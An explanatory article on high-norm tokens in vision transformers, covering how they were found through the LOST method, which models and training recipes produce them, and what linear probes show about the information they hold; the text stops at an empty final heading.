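# High-norm tokens and massive activations in vision transformers

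## How does a vision transformer process an image?

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares called patches, represents each patch as a long list of numbers called a token, and updates all the tokens together over a dozen or more layers. In many trained models, the tokens with the largest magnitude, or norm, are at patches with little visible detail, such as blank sky or bare wall. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) described these high-norm tokens, and the competing explanations for them depend on details of the architecture.

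### From pixels to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard design. It applies the transformer, a type of network that already dominated text processing, to images with as few changes as possible, using patches of an image in place of words.

A vision transformer with patches 16 pixels on a side divides a 224 by 224 colour photograph into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. In general, an image of height $H$ and width $W$ gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches of side $P$. Each patch in the example holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The same learned matrix maps each patch's numbers to a vector of width $D$, called the patch token, which keeps its place in the grid throughout the network.

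The vector does not yet encode where the patch came from, so the network adds a position embedding, a learned vector specific to one slot in the grid. These embeddings carry no information about two-dimensional layout when training starts. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that by the end of training, neighbouring slots had similar embeddings, as did slots in the same row or column. The network adds position information only at this step, before the first layer, so if a token in a late layer no longer reveals its position, the layers in between have lost that information.

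The network adds a [CLS] token (short for "class") to the 196 patch tokens, for a total of 197. This token starts from a learned vector that is the same for every image and corresponds to no patch. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes its role as aggregating information from the whole sequence. Its final value usually serves as the summary of the image.

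### A running vector

Each layer has two blocks. The first is multihead self-attention (MSA), which moves information between tokens. The second is a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both blocks read a normalized copy of the tokens, and both add their result to what was there before:

$$z' = z + \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z')).$$

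LN stands for LayerNorm, the normalization step. The plus signs mean that each block adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it. After 12 layers, a token is the sum of its starting embedding and 24 additions. If an early block adds a large value, that value remains until a later block adds its opposite.

A model's name includes its size and its patch width in pixels, so ViT-L/14 is the Large model with 14×14-pixel patches. Dosovitskiy and colleagues defined the Base, Large and Huge sizes. Caron and colleagues also used a Small model. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues' largest model for *DINOv2* (2023) was the giant, ViT-g.

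| Model | Layers | Width $D$ | Heads | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 12 | 384 | 6 | 21 million |
| ViT-B | 12 | 768 | 12 | 86 million |
| ViT-L | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 307 million |
| ViT-H | 32 | 1,280 | 16 | 632 million |
| ViT-g | 40 | 1,536 | 24 | 1.1 billion |

### Attention, and why its weights must go somewhere

An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel. Within a head, learned matrices turn each token into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The match between token $i$'s query and token $j$'s key determines how much of token $j$'s value flows to token $i$. In the formula of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, the weight and the output are

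$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{D_h}\right)}{\sum_{m} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{D_h}\right)}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j,$$

where $D_h$ is the width of one head, usually $D$ divided by the number of heads (64 in ViT-B). A last learned matrix combines the outputs of all heads into one vector of width $D$, which the block adds to the token.

The function on the left is the softmax. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights for each query sum to one. *Alternatives to the Scaled Dot Product for Attention in the Transformer* (2023) describes these weights as a point on the standard simplex, the set of lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. A list of zeros is not in that set, so a head must always give weight to at least one token.

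Suppose a query matches no key and all 197 scores are −50. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so every weight is 1/197 and the head still returns the plain average of all the values. A head can add almost nothing only if the weighted sum of the values is near zero, for example because nearly all the weight falls on one token with a very small value vector. A score of 10 for one token and 0 for the other 196 is enough to give that token about 99% of the weight.

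Attention heads differ widely in how far across the image they gather information. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the average distance for each head. In the lowest layers, some heads covered most of the image while others stayed local, and the distance grew with depth. Any patch token can therefore receive information about the whole scene early on, even if its own patch is blank.

### Neurons in the MLP

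The MLP has one hidden layer, with 3,072 units in ViT-B, and each unit is a neuron. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, use the word for a single channel after the non-linearity, and it helps to write the block as a sum over such channels:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = c + \sum_i a_i\, u_i, \qquad a_i = \mathrm{GELU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

A neuron therefore has three parts. Its input direction $w_i$ is the pattern it responds to. Its activation $a_i$ is one number per token that measures how strongly the pattern is present in that token. Its output direction $u_i$ is the vector it adds to the token, scaled by the activation. GELU is a smooth curve that stays close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input for large positive ones. GELU has no upper limit, so one neuron with a high activation and a long output vector can change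 a token a great deal in a single step.

Each neuron acts on one position at a time, so it can be inactive at 195 patches and very active at one. A map of its activations across the grid then shows a single bright square.

### What LayerNorm hides

*Layer Normalization* (2016) introduced the step that precedes each block. For a single token $x$, it takes the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ over the $D$ coordinates and rescales. In the full form, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) sets out,

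$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_j = \gamma_j\, \frac{x_j - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta_j,$$

with a learned scale $\gamma_j$ and shift $\beta_j$ for each coordinate. Other tokens play no part in the calculation.

Multiplying a token by ten also multiplies $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by ten, so the output of layer normalization stays the same. A token with a very large norm therefore enters the next attention block at the same scale as its neighbours. If it receives heavy attention there, the cause must be its direction, because normalization has removed its length.

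A vector's length still has an indirect effect, because LayerNorm rescales only the copy that each block reads, not the running vector itself. Adding an update of ordinary size barely changes the direction of a very long vector, so such a token keeps roughly the same direction from layer to layer while the others keep changing.

LayerNorm also shrinks the small coordinates of a lopsided vector to nearly zero. Suppose a token has width 768, with one coordinate at 1,000 and the rest split about equally between 1 and −1. The standard deviation is about 36, nearly all of it due to the large coordinate. Before the learned scale and shift, LayerNorm maps that coordinate to about 28 and all the others to within 0.07 of zero. The information in the small coordinates is now very faint, so the next block receives nearly the same input from any token dominated by the same coordinate in the same direction.

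### Norms, maps and probes

The norm of a token is the length of its vector, $\lVert x \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_j x_j^2}$. Researchers usually measure it at the end of the network but before the final LayerNorm, which would make most of the lengths similar.

Papers on this topic often use two visualizations, attention maps and feature maps, which early papers did not always distinguish. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) defines them separately. An attention map shows how much weight the [CLS] token's query gives to each patch in the last layer, averaged over heads and laid out as a grid. A feature map shows the norms (lengths) of the output token vectors in the same layout, although elsewhere in computer vision the term often means the whole grid of vectors. A patch that is bright in one map is not necessarily bright in the other.

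To find out what a token contains, researchers train a linear probe. They freeze the network, collect its tokens for many images, and fit a linear classifier or regressor that predicts a property from the token alone. Baxevanakis and colleagues, for example, use one linear layer to predict which grid position a token came from, and another to reconstruct the $P^2 \times 3$ pixel values of its patch. A third probe predicts the category of the whole image from a single token.

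A successful probe shows that the information is there in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but not necessarily that the network uses it. If a probe fails, the information may still be present in a non-linear form. The scores also depend on the fitting procedure. Caron and colleagues saw large swings in accuracy when they varied settings such as the learning rate, so they added a nearest-neighbour test that needs almost no tuning.

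A model can classify an image from the [CLS] token alone, but dense tasks require a prediction at every location and so depend on the patch tokens. Darcet and colleagues tested two common dense tasks, using linear models on frozen features. Semantic segmentation on the ADE20k dataset assigns a category to each pixel. It is scored by the overlap between predicted and true regions, divided by the total area they cover and averaged over categories. Depth estimation on NYUd predicts the distance to each point in a single image and is scored by root mean square error. A patch token that has lost its local content should hurt performance on these tasks long before it affects classification.

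### The models that recur

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of model families, which share the architecture above and differ mainly in their training.

DINO, from Caron and colleagues, learns from images without labels. Two copies of the network, a "student" and a "teacher", receive different crops of the same picture, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a slow running average of the student's. The teacher sees only large crops, while the student also sees small ones, so the student has to infer the whole from a part. DINO became well known for its attention maps, which trace the outlines of objects even though the model was never shown an outline. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) cites a comparison in which masks cut from DINO's attention reach an overlap score of 45.9 with the true objects, against 27.3 for a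 vision transformer trained with labels.

In DINOv2, Oquab and colleagues scaled DINO's training up to 142 million curated images. They also added a loss that acts directly on the patch tokens, whereas DINO's loss applies only to [CLS]. They hid some patches from the student, which had to match the teacher's output at the hidden positions.

CLIP trains an image network and a text network together so that an image and its caption produce similar vectors. The original CLIP, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), used 400 million image-caption pairs. OpenCLIP is the open-source counterpart, and *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) trained its models on up to two billion public pairs. CLIP and OpenCLIP models improve with scale at different rates despite identical architectures, so a finding about one needs checking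 in the other.

DeiT-III is a recipe for ordinary supervised training on labelled images. In *DeiT III* (2022), a ViT-B trained this way reaches 85.7% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard classification benchmark, and a ViT-H reaches 87.2%.

The masked autoencoder (MAE) hides part of the image and trains the network to fill it in. Oquab and colleagues note that MAE's features need further supervised training to do well on other tasks, while DINOv2's features work without it.

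### Finding objects with LOST

*Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels* (Siméoni, Puy and colleagues, 2021) introduces LOST, a method built on DINO that draws a box around one object in an image. It requires no annotation at any stage and works only by comparing patches of that image with each other.

LOST represents each patch by its key from the last attention layer, with the keys of all heads joined end to end. It takes the dot product of the keys for every pair of patches and links the two patches if the result is zero or more. The patch with the fewest links becomes the seed, the first guess at a piece of an object.

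That choice assumes that patches within an object resemble each other more than they resemble the background, and vice versa, and that the object covers less area than the background. If so, an object patch resembles fewer other patches than a background patch does.

Next, LOST selects more seeds from the patches with the fewest links, typically the lowest 100, keeping those that have a non-negative dot product with the first seed. It then builds a mask from every patch whose dot products with the seeds add up to zero or more. Finally, it keeps the connected region of the mask that contains the first seed and outputs the tightest box around that region.

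Siméoni and colleagues counted a box as correct if its intersection with a labelled object's box exceeded half of their combined area. With DINO's ViT-S/16 features, LOST produced a correct box for 61.9% of PASCAL VOC 2007 images. A simpler baseline, which draws its box from DINO's [CLS] attention map, scored 45.8%. Features from a convolutional network with the same DINO training gave 36.8%, so self-supervision alone does not account for the result. If an object fills most of the frame, the second assumption fails and the seed may land in the background.

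Another weakness of LOST is that it needs the background patches to resemble one another. A patch of empty sky with an unusual key would have few links and could be mistaken for an object. DINOv2 is a stronger model than DINO on nearly every other measure, but when Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on it, the results were disappointing. Looking for the reason led them to the high-norm tokens.

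## How were the high-norm tokens found, and which models have them?

When Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on different models, it drew a correct box for 35.3% of the PASCAL VOC 2007 images with DINOv2, 61.9% with DINO and 38.8% with OpenCLIP. DINOv2 otherwise has excellent local features, but here it did no better than OpenCLIP, which was trained on captions.

To see how DINO differed from DINOv2, Darcet and colleagues compared the last-layer attention maps of four model families. The maps of DeiT-III, OpenCLIP and DINOv2 all contained isolated bright spots, often on plain background. DINO, which had become well known for its clean maps, was the only one without these spots.

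The output tokens at these spots also had unusually large norms. In DINOv2's ViT-g/14, the distribution of norms over a small set of images had two separate peaks. Most patch tokens had norms between 0 and 100, and a small group had norms roughly ten times the usual size. Darcet and colleagues set a cutoff of 150 by hand, and 2.37% of the tokens exceeded it, or about six patches per image on a 16 by 16 grid. DINO's ViT-B/16 had no such high-norm group. The right cutoff depends on the model. Jiang and colleagues use 150 for DINOv2-L but 75 for OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16.

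These tokens account for much of LOST's failure, because a background patch with an unusual key can become its seed. Darcet and colleagues retrained DINOv2 with register tokens, which are extra input tokens that the model discards at the output. The high norms disappeared from the image patches, and the LOST score rose to 55.4%, which closed about three quarters of the gap to DINO's score.

The same change did not help OpenCLIP, whose score fell from 38.8% to 37.1%. Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on that model's value vectors instead of its keys. The spots are visible in OpenCLIP's keys and queries but not in its values, so LOST already had a smooth map before the change. OpenCLIP's modest score must have some other cause.

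### Depth, training time and size

In the 40-layer ViT-g, the high-norm tokens separate from the rest around layer 15. Darcet and colleagues saw them only after the first third of training. Of six DINOv2 sizes, from Tiny to giant, only Large, Huge and giant had high-norm tokens.

High-norm tokens first appear at different relative depths in different models. At each layer, Jiang and colleagues averaged the largest patch norm per image over 1,000 ImageNet images. This average jumped at layer 6 of 12 in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 and at layer 17 of 24 in DINOv2-L. In both models, the [CLS] token began attending very strongly to a few patches shortly after the jump.

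Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers*, mapped the norms in SigLIP2-B, an image network trained with text, and found severe high-norm tokens even later, in its last few layers. They also examined a diffusion transformer, a model that generates images by removing noise in steps. Its high norms grew weaker as the noise level rose and were concentrated in the middle layers, so anyone who looks only at the model's output could miss them.

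Large models still produce these tokens under newer training recipes. *DINOv3* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 150,000 iterations without registers or any other countermeasure, and high-norm patches appeared in the sky and in other areas with little detail.

The size threshold at ViT-L applies to DINOv2, not to vision transformers in general. Darcet and colleagues found the artifacts in OpenCLIP and DeiT-III at Base as well as Large size, but later discussions often reduce their result to a rule about models with more than 300 million parameters.

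### Redundant patches, borders and stripes

High-norm tokens tend to occur where a patch looks like its surroundings. Darcet and colleagues measured the cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths) between each patch and its four neighbours immediately after the patch embedding. Patches that later became high-norm tokens were much more similar to their neighbours than other patches were. The attention and MLP blocks could not have caused this similarity, because they had not yet run.

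Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model can discard the content of such a patch without losing much, since its neighbours contain almost the same information. Consistent with this, their probes did poorly at predicting a patch's pixels and position from its high-norm token.

The tokens are also more common near the border of the grid than in the centre. Darcet and colleagues attribute this to photographers usually placing the subject in the middle, which leaves more background at the edges. That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it on pictures with an empty centre.

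In the official DINOv2 model, the high-norm tokens also formed vertical stripes. At some positions, more than 20% of tokens were high-norm, compared with 2.37% overall. Darcet and colleagues traced the stripes to a detail of the training code.

DINOv2 learns a 16 by 16 map of position embeddings. During training, the code also shrinks this map to 7 by 7 to match the grid of a smaller crop. It uses bicubic interpolation, which computes each new embedding as a weighted sum of nearby old ones. Without antialiasing, a smoothing step that spreads the weights more evenly, some old embeddings get much more weight than others. Gradients pass back through the same weights, so those positions receive larger updates.

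To check this, Darcet and colleagues sent a gradient of equal size back from every cell of the 7 by 7 map. The gradient that reached the 16 by 16 map had stripes similar to those of the high-norm tokens. When they trained models with antialiasing, the stripes disappeared.

A patch's position, as well as its content, therefore influences whether it becomes high-norm. Position could also explain at least part of the border effect, because border positions have their own learned embeddings. Comparing how often equally plain patches become high-norm at the edge and in the centre would separate the effects of position and content.

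### Two replication studies

Baxevanakis and colleagues tested five claims from the 2023 paper on a wider range of models, using public checkpoints of DINO, DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III. To measure the norm distributions, they ran 5,000 ImageNet validation images through each model and recorded the output norms before the final LayerNorm. To compare token types, they classed a token as an outlier if its norm was in the top 2% for that model.

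They confirmed the main findings for ViT-g. A high-norm patch in that model was about 2.5 times as likely as a normal one to be in an area with little information. They also found high-norm tokens in the largest OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models.

Across model families, size was a poor predictor of high-norm tokens. OpenCLIP-B had at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H, and its norms were higher. DeiT-III's Small model also had them, while DINO and the Small and Base versions of DINOv2 had clean feature maps. The relation to redundancy reversed in DINOv2-S, where the top 2% of tokens by norm were at patches less similar to their neighbours than the rest.

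The affected models differ in their norm distributions. OpenCLIP-B has two peaks, like ViT-g. DeiT-III-S has a single peak with a long tail. Most of its norms lie between 200 and 900, and the tail extends to about 1,400. Its feature maps look noisy, without the sharp bright spots of OpenCLIP-B. DINOv2-B has one narrow, symmetric peak.

A year earlier, in *Registers in Small Vision Transformers*, Bach, Bakker and colleagues (2025) had studied DeiT-III-S on its own, including how registers affect the local and global information in its features. They found that the model has high-norm tokens and that registers only partly solved the problem. The long tail in DeiT-III-S may help explain this, because a continuous range of norms has no separate group to remove. The two replications agree that small models can be affected, but they are not fully independent, since Konrad Szewczyk is an author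 of both.

Baxevanakis and colleagues also tested two hierarchical designs, which process the image at several resolutions. Swin restricts attention to small windows, which shift between layers. PVT reduces the grid from stage to stage and adds convolutions, which mix neighbouring positions directly. Neither has a [CLS] token, so they made the attention maps by averaging the attention each position received from all queries.

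All the PVT models except the smallest had norm distributions with two peaks, including PVT-b2, which has only 25.4 million parameters. High norms in PVT-b2 were unrelated to redundancy, since high-norm and normal patches both had near-zero similarity to their neighbours. In Swin, high norms covered coherent regions of the image instead of isolated patches, and high-norm patches were only slightly more similar to their neighbours than other patches were. A large norm in these networks need not indicate the same behaviour as in a plain vision transformer. Baxevanakis and colleagues' probes of the tokens' contents also gave different results for the two designs.

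### What a top-2% cutoff counts

Darcet and colleagues chose their cutoff after seeing two peaks in the distribution of token norms. If a model has no second peak, a fixed cutoff such as 150 may select no tokens, but a cutoff at the top 2% will still select 20,000 out of a million.

If a model's token norms follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2, the top 2% begins at about 54, only 8% above the mean. The procedure gives these tokens the same label as tokens in ViT-g with ten times the usual norm.

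This is why Baxevanakis and colleagues, who use DINOv2-S as a contrast case, can report results for its "outlier" tokens while also describing the model as free of outliers. The reversed similarity in DINOv2-S therefore describes the ordinary tokens with the largest norms, and does not contradict the link between high-norm tokens and redundant patches.

The percentile can also be too strict. If 2.37% of tokens in ViT-g are high-norm, a 2% cutoff leaves about one in six of them in the "normal" group, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

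*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) depends heavily on this choice. Varma, Rufail and colleagues labelled the top 2.37% of tokens by norm at layer 8 of DINOv2-S as outliers, using the share that Darcet and colleagues had measured at the output of the larger ViT-g. They then trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each token as a combination of a few features from a large learned set.

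Switching off the five most active features of the "outlier" tokens lowered the cosine similarity between the original and altered representations by 0.31%, compared with 0.65% for features learned from all of that model's tokens. In a version of DINOv2-S with registers, removing register features lowered it by 48.17%. Varma and colleagues conclude that high-norm tokens carry mainly texture and background structure and matter little to the rest of the network.

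The tokens in that experiment may not have been high-norm in the same sense as those in ViT-g. Darcet and colleagues and Baxevanakis and colleagues both found no high-norm group at the output of DINOv2-S, so these tokens may just have the largest norms in a continuous range. Layer 8 could still contain a high-norm group that disappears by layer 12, which a histogram of the layer-8 norms would show. Without that histogram, the 0.31% figure is weak evidence about the high-norm tokens of larger models.

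### Does DINOv2-L have artifacts without high norms?

Darcet and colleagues used "artifact", "outlier" and "high-norm token" for the same thing. Baxevanakis and colleagues object that a bright spot in an attention map need not be a high-norm token.

Their main example is DINOv2-L. In their sample images, the attention maps have strong spots where the feature maps are much cleaner. They call the patches at those spots high-attention tokens rather than high-norm tokens, and conclude that the match between the two maps in ViT-g does not generalize.

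The distinction is right, but the example is less clear than it looks because the two maps use tokens from different layers. The last attention block computes its map from the output of the second-to-last layer, while the feature map shows the tokens after the last attention block and MLP have added their updates. A token can therefore have a very large norm when it enters the last attention block and a much smaller one in the feature map.

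Jiang and colleagues report that the largest patch norm in DINOv2-L rises sharply at layer 17, stays high, and falls at the last layer. This drop made high-norm tokens hard to tell from normal ones at the output, so the researchers identified them at layer 22, the second-to-last layer when counting from zero. Since each block only adds to the running vector, the last layer must add a vector that largely cancels the existing one.

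Together, the two papers suggest that the attention spots in DINOv2-L are at patches that had high norms until the final layer. This is an inference, since neither group compared layer-22 norms with last-layer attention on the images that Baxevanakis and colleagues show. An intervention by Jiang and colleagues supports it. When they gave a randomly chosen patch in DINOv2-L a high norm, the [CLS] token's last-layer attention moved to that patch.

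Baxevanakis and colleagues found that a few high-norm tokens do remain in DINOv2-L's final feature map, and that they match tokens with unusually long keys. The layer-by-layer maps in their paper get worse after the middle of the network, improve for a few blocks and then get worse again, although the maximum norm suggests a simple rise and fall. Darcet and colleagues also trained their own ViT-L with the DINOv2 method on ImageNet-22k, and found clear high norms at its output, at the same patches as the artifacts. The drop at the last layer may therefore depend on the training run.

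SigLIP2-B shows a drop like the one in DINOv2-L. Wu and colleagues found that its high norms were strongest in the second-to-last layer and milder at the output. They suggest that a reconstruction-related part of SigLIP 2's training may be responsible, but they did not test this.

Final-layer norms can therefore understate how many models have high-norm tokens. DINOv2-S shows no high-norm tokens at its output, but some patches in its last block have unusually long keys and unusually short queries and values. Long keys don't necessarily mean high-norm tokens, because LayerNorm rescales each token before the network computes its key. Still, it would be worth measuring token norms at every layer before calling the small DINOv2 models unaffected.

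Baxevanakis and colleagues found no consistent relation across models between the lengths of the query, key and value vectors and the output norms. Patches where all three vectors were short became the high-norm tokens of the final map in OpenCLIP-B, but patches with equally short vectors had ordinary output norms in DeiT-III-M.

### Which training recipes produce them?

The table lists the results for each family. Unless it says otherwise, they refer to norms or feature maps at the output.

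| Family | Training signal | Artifacts or high-norm tokens | None found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | Images only | | S (Baxevanakis and colleagues); B (Darcet and colleagues) |
| DINOv2 | Images only, with an added patch-level loss | L, H, g (Darcet and colleagues) | Tiny, S, B (Darcet and colleagues) |
| DINOv3, no registers | Images only | 7B (*DINOv3*) | |
| OpenCLIP | Captions | B, L (Darcet and colleagues); H, G (Baxevanakis and colleagues) | |
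| SigLIP 2 | Captions and other losses | B, strongest before the last layer (Wu and colleagues) | |
| DeiT-III | Labels | S (Bach and colleagues); B, L (Darcet and colleagues); H (Baxevanakis and colleagues) | |
| MAE | Hidden pixels | | L, judged from principal components (Darcet and colleagues) |

High-norm tokens can appear in models trained with labels, with captions or with images alone, so no single kind of supervision is responsible. The tokens do not depend on one dataset either, since DINOv2 models trained on ImageNet-22k and on the 142 million curated images both have them. Darcet and colleagues report that model size and training length matter and that the training method has some influence, but they could not fully determine which other aspects of training matter.

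The best clue to the cause comes from the masked autoencoder (MAE). Darcet and colleagues saw no artifacts in a ViT-L trained as an MAE, although a DINOv2 model of the same size has them. MAE's loss applies only to individual patches, and nothing in its training requires a summary of the whole image. They therefore suggest that high-norm tokens arise when the training objective makes the network gather global information. However, they base the MAE observation on a picture of the three main directions of variation in the features rather than a histogram of norms.

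Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, propose a related cause that they call lazy aggregation. They argue that the network takes a shortcut and uses irrelevant background patches to represent the whole scene, because a label or caption describes the whole image and global attention lets every patch receive information from every other. Their remedy, which selects the patch features that enter the [CLS] token, improved results on 12 benchmarks under label, text and self-supervision. They identify artifacts by the similarity between each patch and the [CLS] token, so their findings apply to high-norm tokens only to the extent that those tokens are also artifacts by this measure.

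Either explanation would fit MAE, but DINO is harder to explain. Its loss applies only to [CLS] and it uses global attention, yet its maps are clean. This may be because the DINO models in these comparisons are Small and Base, sizes at which DINOv2 is clean too. Darcet and colleagues' most striking contrast is between a DINO ViT-B/16 and a DINOv2 ViT-g/14, which has about thirteen times as many parameters and a different patch size, and was trained on far more data. Testing a DINO model at size Large or above would show whether the method itself prevents high-norm tokens.

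DINO and OpenCLIP both exist as a ViT-B/16, but only OpenCLIP's has high-norm tokens, so size alone cannot explain the difference. The two models differ in their data, loss and length of training, and no published comparison has varied these one at a time.

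## What information do high-norm tokens contain?

Darcet and colleagues propose that the model discards the content of redundant patches and reuses their tokens. If so, a high-norm token should contain little information about its own patch and a lot about the rest of the image. They tested this on DINOv2's ViT-g with linear probes that predict position, pixels or class from a single token.

Darcet and colleagues used the position and pixel probes to test for local content and the class probe to test for global content. For the class probe, they picked one token at random, either normal or high-norm, from each image in a labelled dataset, then trained a logistic regression to predict an image's class from its token.

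### Position and pixels

A poor score on the position probe means the token has lost the information in its position embedding or now holds it in a form the probe cannot read.

| Token in DINOv2 ViT-g | Position accuracy | Average distance from true position | Pixel reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 41.7% | 0.79 | 18.38 |
| High-norm | 22.8% | 5.09 | 25.23 |

An accuracy of 22.8% is far above chance, which is about 0.4% on a 16 by 16 grid. The difference between normal and high-norm tokens is clearer in the distances. A correct guess has a distance of zero, so the wrong guesses for normal tokens are off by an average of 0.79/0.583, or about 1.4 patches, which is roughly the distance to a diagonal neighbour. The wrong guesses for high-norm tokens are off by about 6.6 patches on average, which is no better than always guessing the centre of the grid.

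The probe's 22.8% accuracy probably means that some high-norm tokens keep information about their position while most lose it. The probe could also get some correct answers by predicting positions where high-norm tokens are common, such as the stripes in the official DINOv2 model, but this can't explain much of its accuracy. With about six high-norm tokens per image, a position that is high-norm in 20% of images accounts for only about 3% of all high-norm tokens.

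The reconstruction error is 37% higher for high-norm tokens, even though they tend to be at plain patches. Plain patches should be easier to reconstruct because they contain little detail. For example, a single colour describes most of a patch of sky.

Both results may depend on how the linear models were trained. Darcet and colleagues trained one model per task on the patch tokens and compared its scores on normal and high-norm tokens. If they used the tokens in their natural proportions, normal tokens outnumbered high-norm ones by about forty to one, so the model would mainly fit the normal tokens. High-norm tokens could then score badly because they encode local information in different directions from normal tokens. Training a separate model on only high-norm tokens would test this.

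### Why is the class gap larger on some datasets?

High-norm tokens gave higher accuracy than normal ones on all 14 classification datasets that Darcet and colleagues tried. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, for nine of them.

| Dataset | Categories | Normal | High-norm | [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Mixed | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| Places205 | Scenes | 53.1 | 55.1 | 66.4 |
| SUN397 | Scenes | 37.7 | 78.5 | 78.6 |
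| CIFAR-10 | Ten broad categories | 97.1 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| Caltech-101 | Objects | 73.2 | 97.6 | 96.9 |
| Flowers | Flower species | 59.5 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| CUB | Bird species | 18.6 | 84.9 | 91.3 |
| Aircraft | Aircraft models | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Cars | Car models | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |

The accuracy gap between high-norm and normal tokens is 62 points on Aircraft and 74 on Cars, but only 3 on ImageNet. One reason the ImageNet gap is small is that normal tokens already contain rough information about the whole image. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so at the usual input width of 224, a 14-pixel patch covers about two by two of the original pixels. That is too little to identify an object, yet the right category can be predicted from a random normal token 97.1% of the time. Attention must have brought in the information from other patches.

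A rough idea of an image is enough to tell a frog from a truck, but telling one airliner from another takes details such as the shape of the tail or the number of engines. A random patch is unlikely to show these details. The high-norm tokens evidently contain such details from elsewhere in the image, since classification accuracy with them is within about eight points of accuracy with [CLS] on Aircraft and six on Cars.

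The small gap on ImageNet is also partly due to an oddly low score for the high-norm tokens. They trail [CLS] by 17 points on ImageNet and 11 on Places205, but by less than a point on SUN397, which, like Places205, consists of scenes. ImageNet and Places205 are much larger than the other datasets, so the classifiers may have needed different training settings, but this is a guess.

Other studies found larger gaps on ImageNet. In DINOv2-L, Jiang and colleagues measured 84.5% accuracy for a high-norm token, 85.6% for [CLS], and 73.3% for a patch from the centre of the image, which is more likely than a random patch to show the main object. On CIFAR-100, the central patch scored 88.1% and the high-norm token 92.8%. Testing central patches on Aircraft or Cars would show how much of the gap there comes from random patches that miss the vehicle.

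### The same probes on six models

Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the three probes on four plain vision transformers and two hierarchical ones. They trained one position probe and one pixel probe per model, then scored the 2% of tokens with the highest norms separately from the rest. For the class probe, they used 200,000 ImageNet images that each had at least one token in the top 2%.

Each table cell gives the score for normal tokens, then the score for top-2% tokens. The centre guess is the average distance that results from always guessing the middle of the grid.

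| Model | Position accuracy (%) | Average distance | Centre guess | Pixel error | Class accuracy (%) | [CLS] class accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 45.5 / 7.6 | 0.67 / 7.41 | 14.15 | 337 / 926 | 50.0 / 68.3 | 81.6 |
| DINOv2-S | 28.1 / 19.2 | 1.07 / 1.27 | 14.15 | 383 / 522 | 55.6 / 57.0 | 74.8 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8 / 8.2 | 3.87 / 6.38 | 5.35 | 573 / 984 | 59.2 / 69.5 | 75.8 |
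| DeiT3-M | 7.5 / 7.1 | 4.29 / 3.88 | 5.35 | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2 / 79.0 | 81.1 |
| Swin-S | 19.4 / 13.4 | 2.67 / 2.59 | 3.04 | 3,945 / 3,687 | 74.1 / 76.2 | 82.0 |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8 / 100 | 1.21 / 0 | 2.65 | 3,826 / 5,132 | 69.3 / 63.5 | 80.9 |

For Swin and PVT, the last column uses the average of all output tokens.

High-norm tokens predict the class better than normal ones, by 18 points in DINOv2-G and by about 10 in OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M. The difference is only 1.4 points in DINOv2-S, which has no separate high-norm group at its output. This suggests that a larger norm alone does not make a token better at predicting the class.

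High-norm tokens show a clear loss of position information only in DINOv2-G. In OpenCLIP-B, they have slightly higher position accuracy than normal tokens but a larger average distance. In DeiT3-M, they have slightly lower accuracy but a smaller distance. Baxevanakis and colleagues' position results for these two smaller models are mixed, although they write that the models' high-norm tokens also do worse on local tasks.

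Normal tokens in OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M contain little position information. Their average distances of 3.87 and 4.29 are not far below the 5.35 from guessing the centre. Normal tokens in DINOv2 keep far more, which Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute to its patch-level loss. A token that loses this information can therefore stand out in DINOv2-G, whereas in the other two models nearly every token has lost most of it by the output.

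The trained probe's distance error of 6.38 on OpenCLIP-B's high-norm tokens is larger than the 5.35 from always guessing the centre, possibly because the 5.35 is an average over all positions. If the high-norm tokens are mostly near the border, always guessing the centre would give an error above 5.35 for them.

The pixel results are more consistent. In all four plain transformers, the top-2% tokens have higher error, ranging from 1.4 times the normal error in DINOv2-S to 2.7 times in DINOv2-G. The ratio in DINOv2-S may just reflect harder patches, since its largest norms occur where a patch differs from its neighbours. This explanation does not apply to the other three models, where high-norm tokens are at redundant patches.

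### PVT-b2's perfect position score

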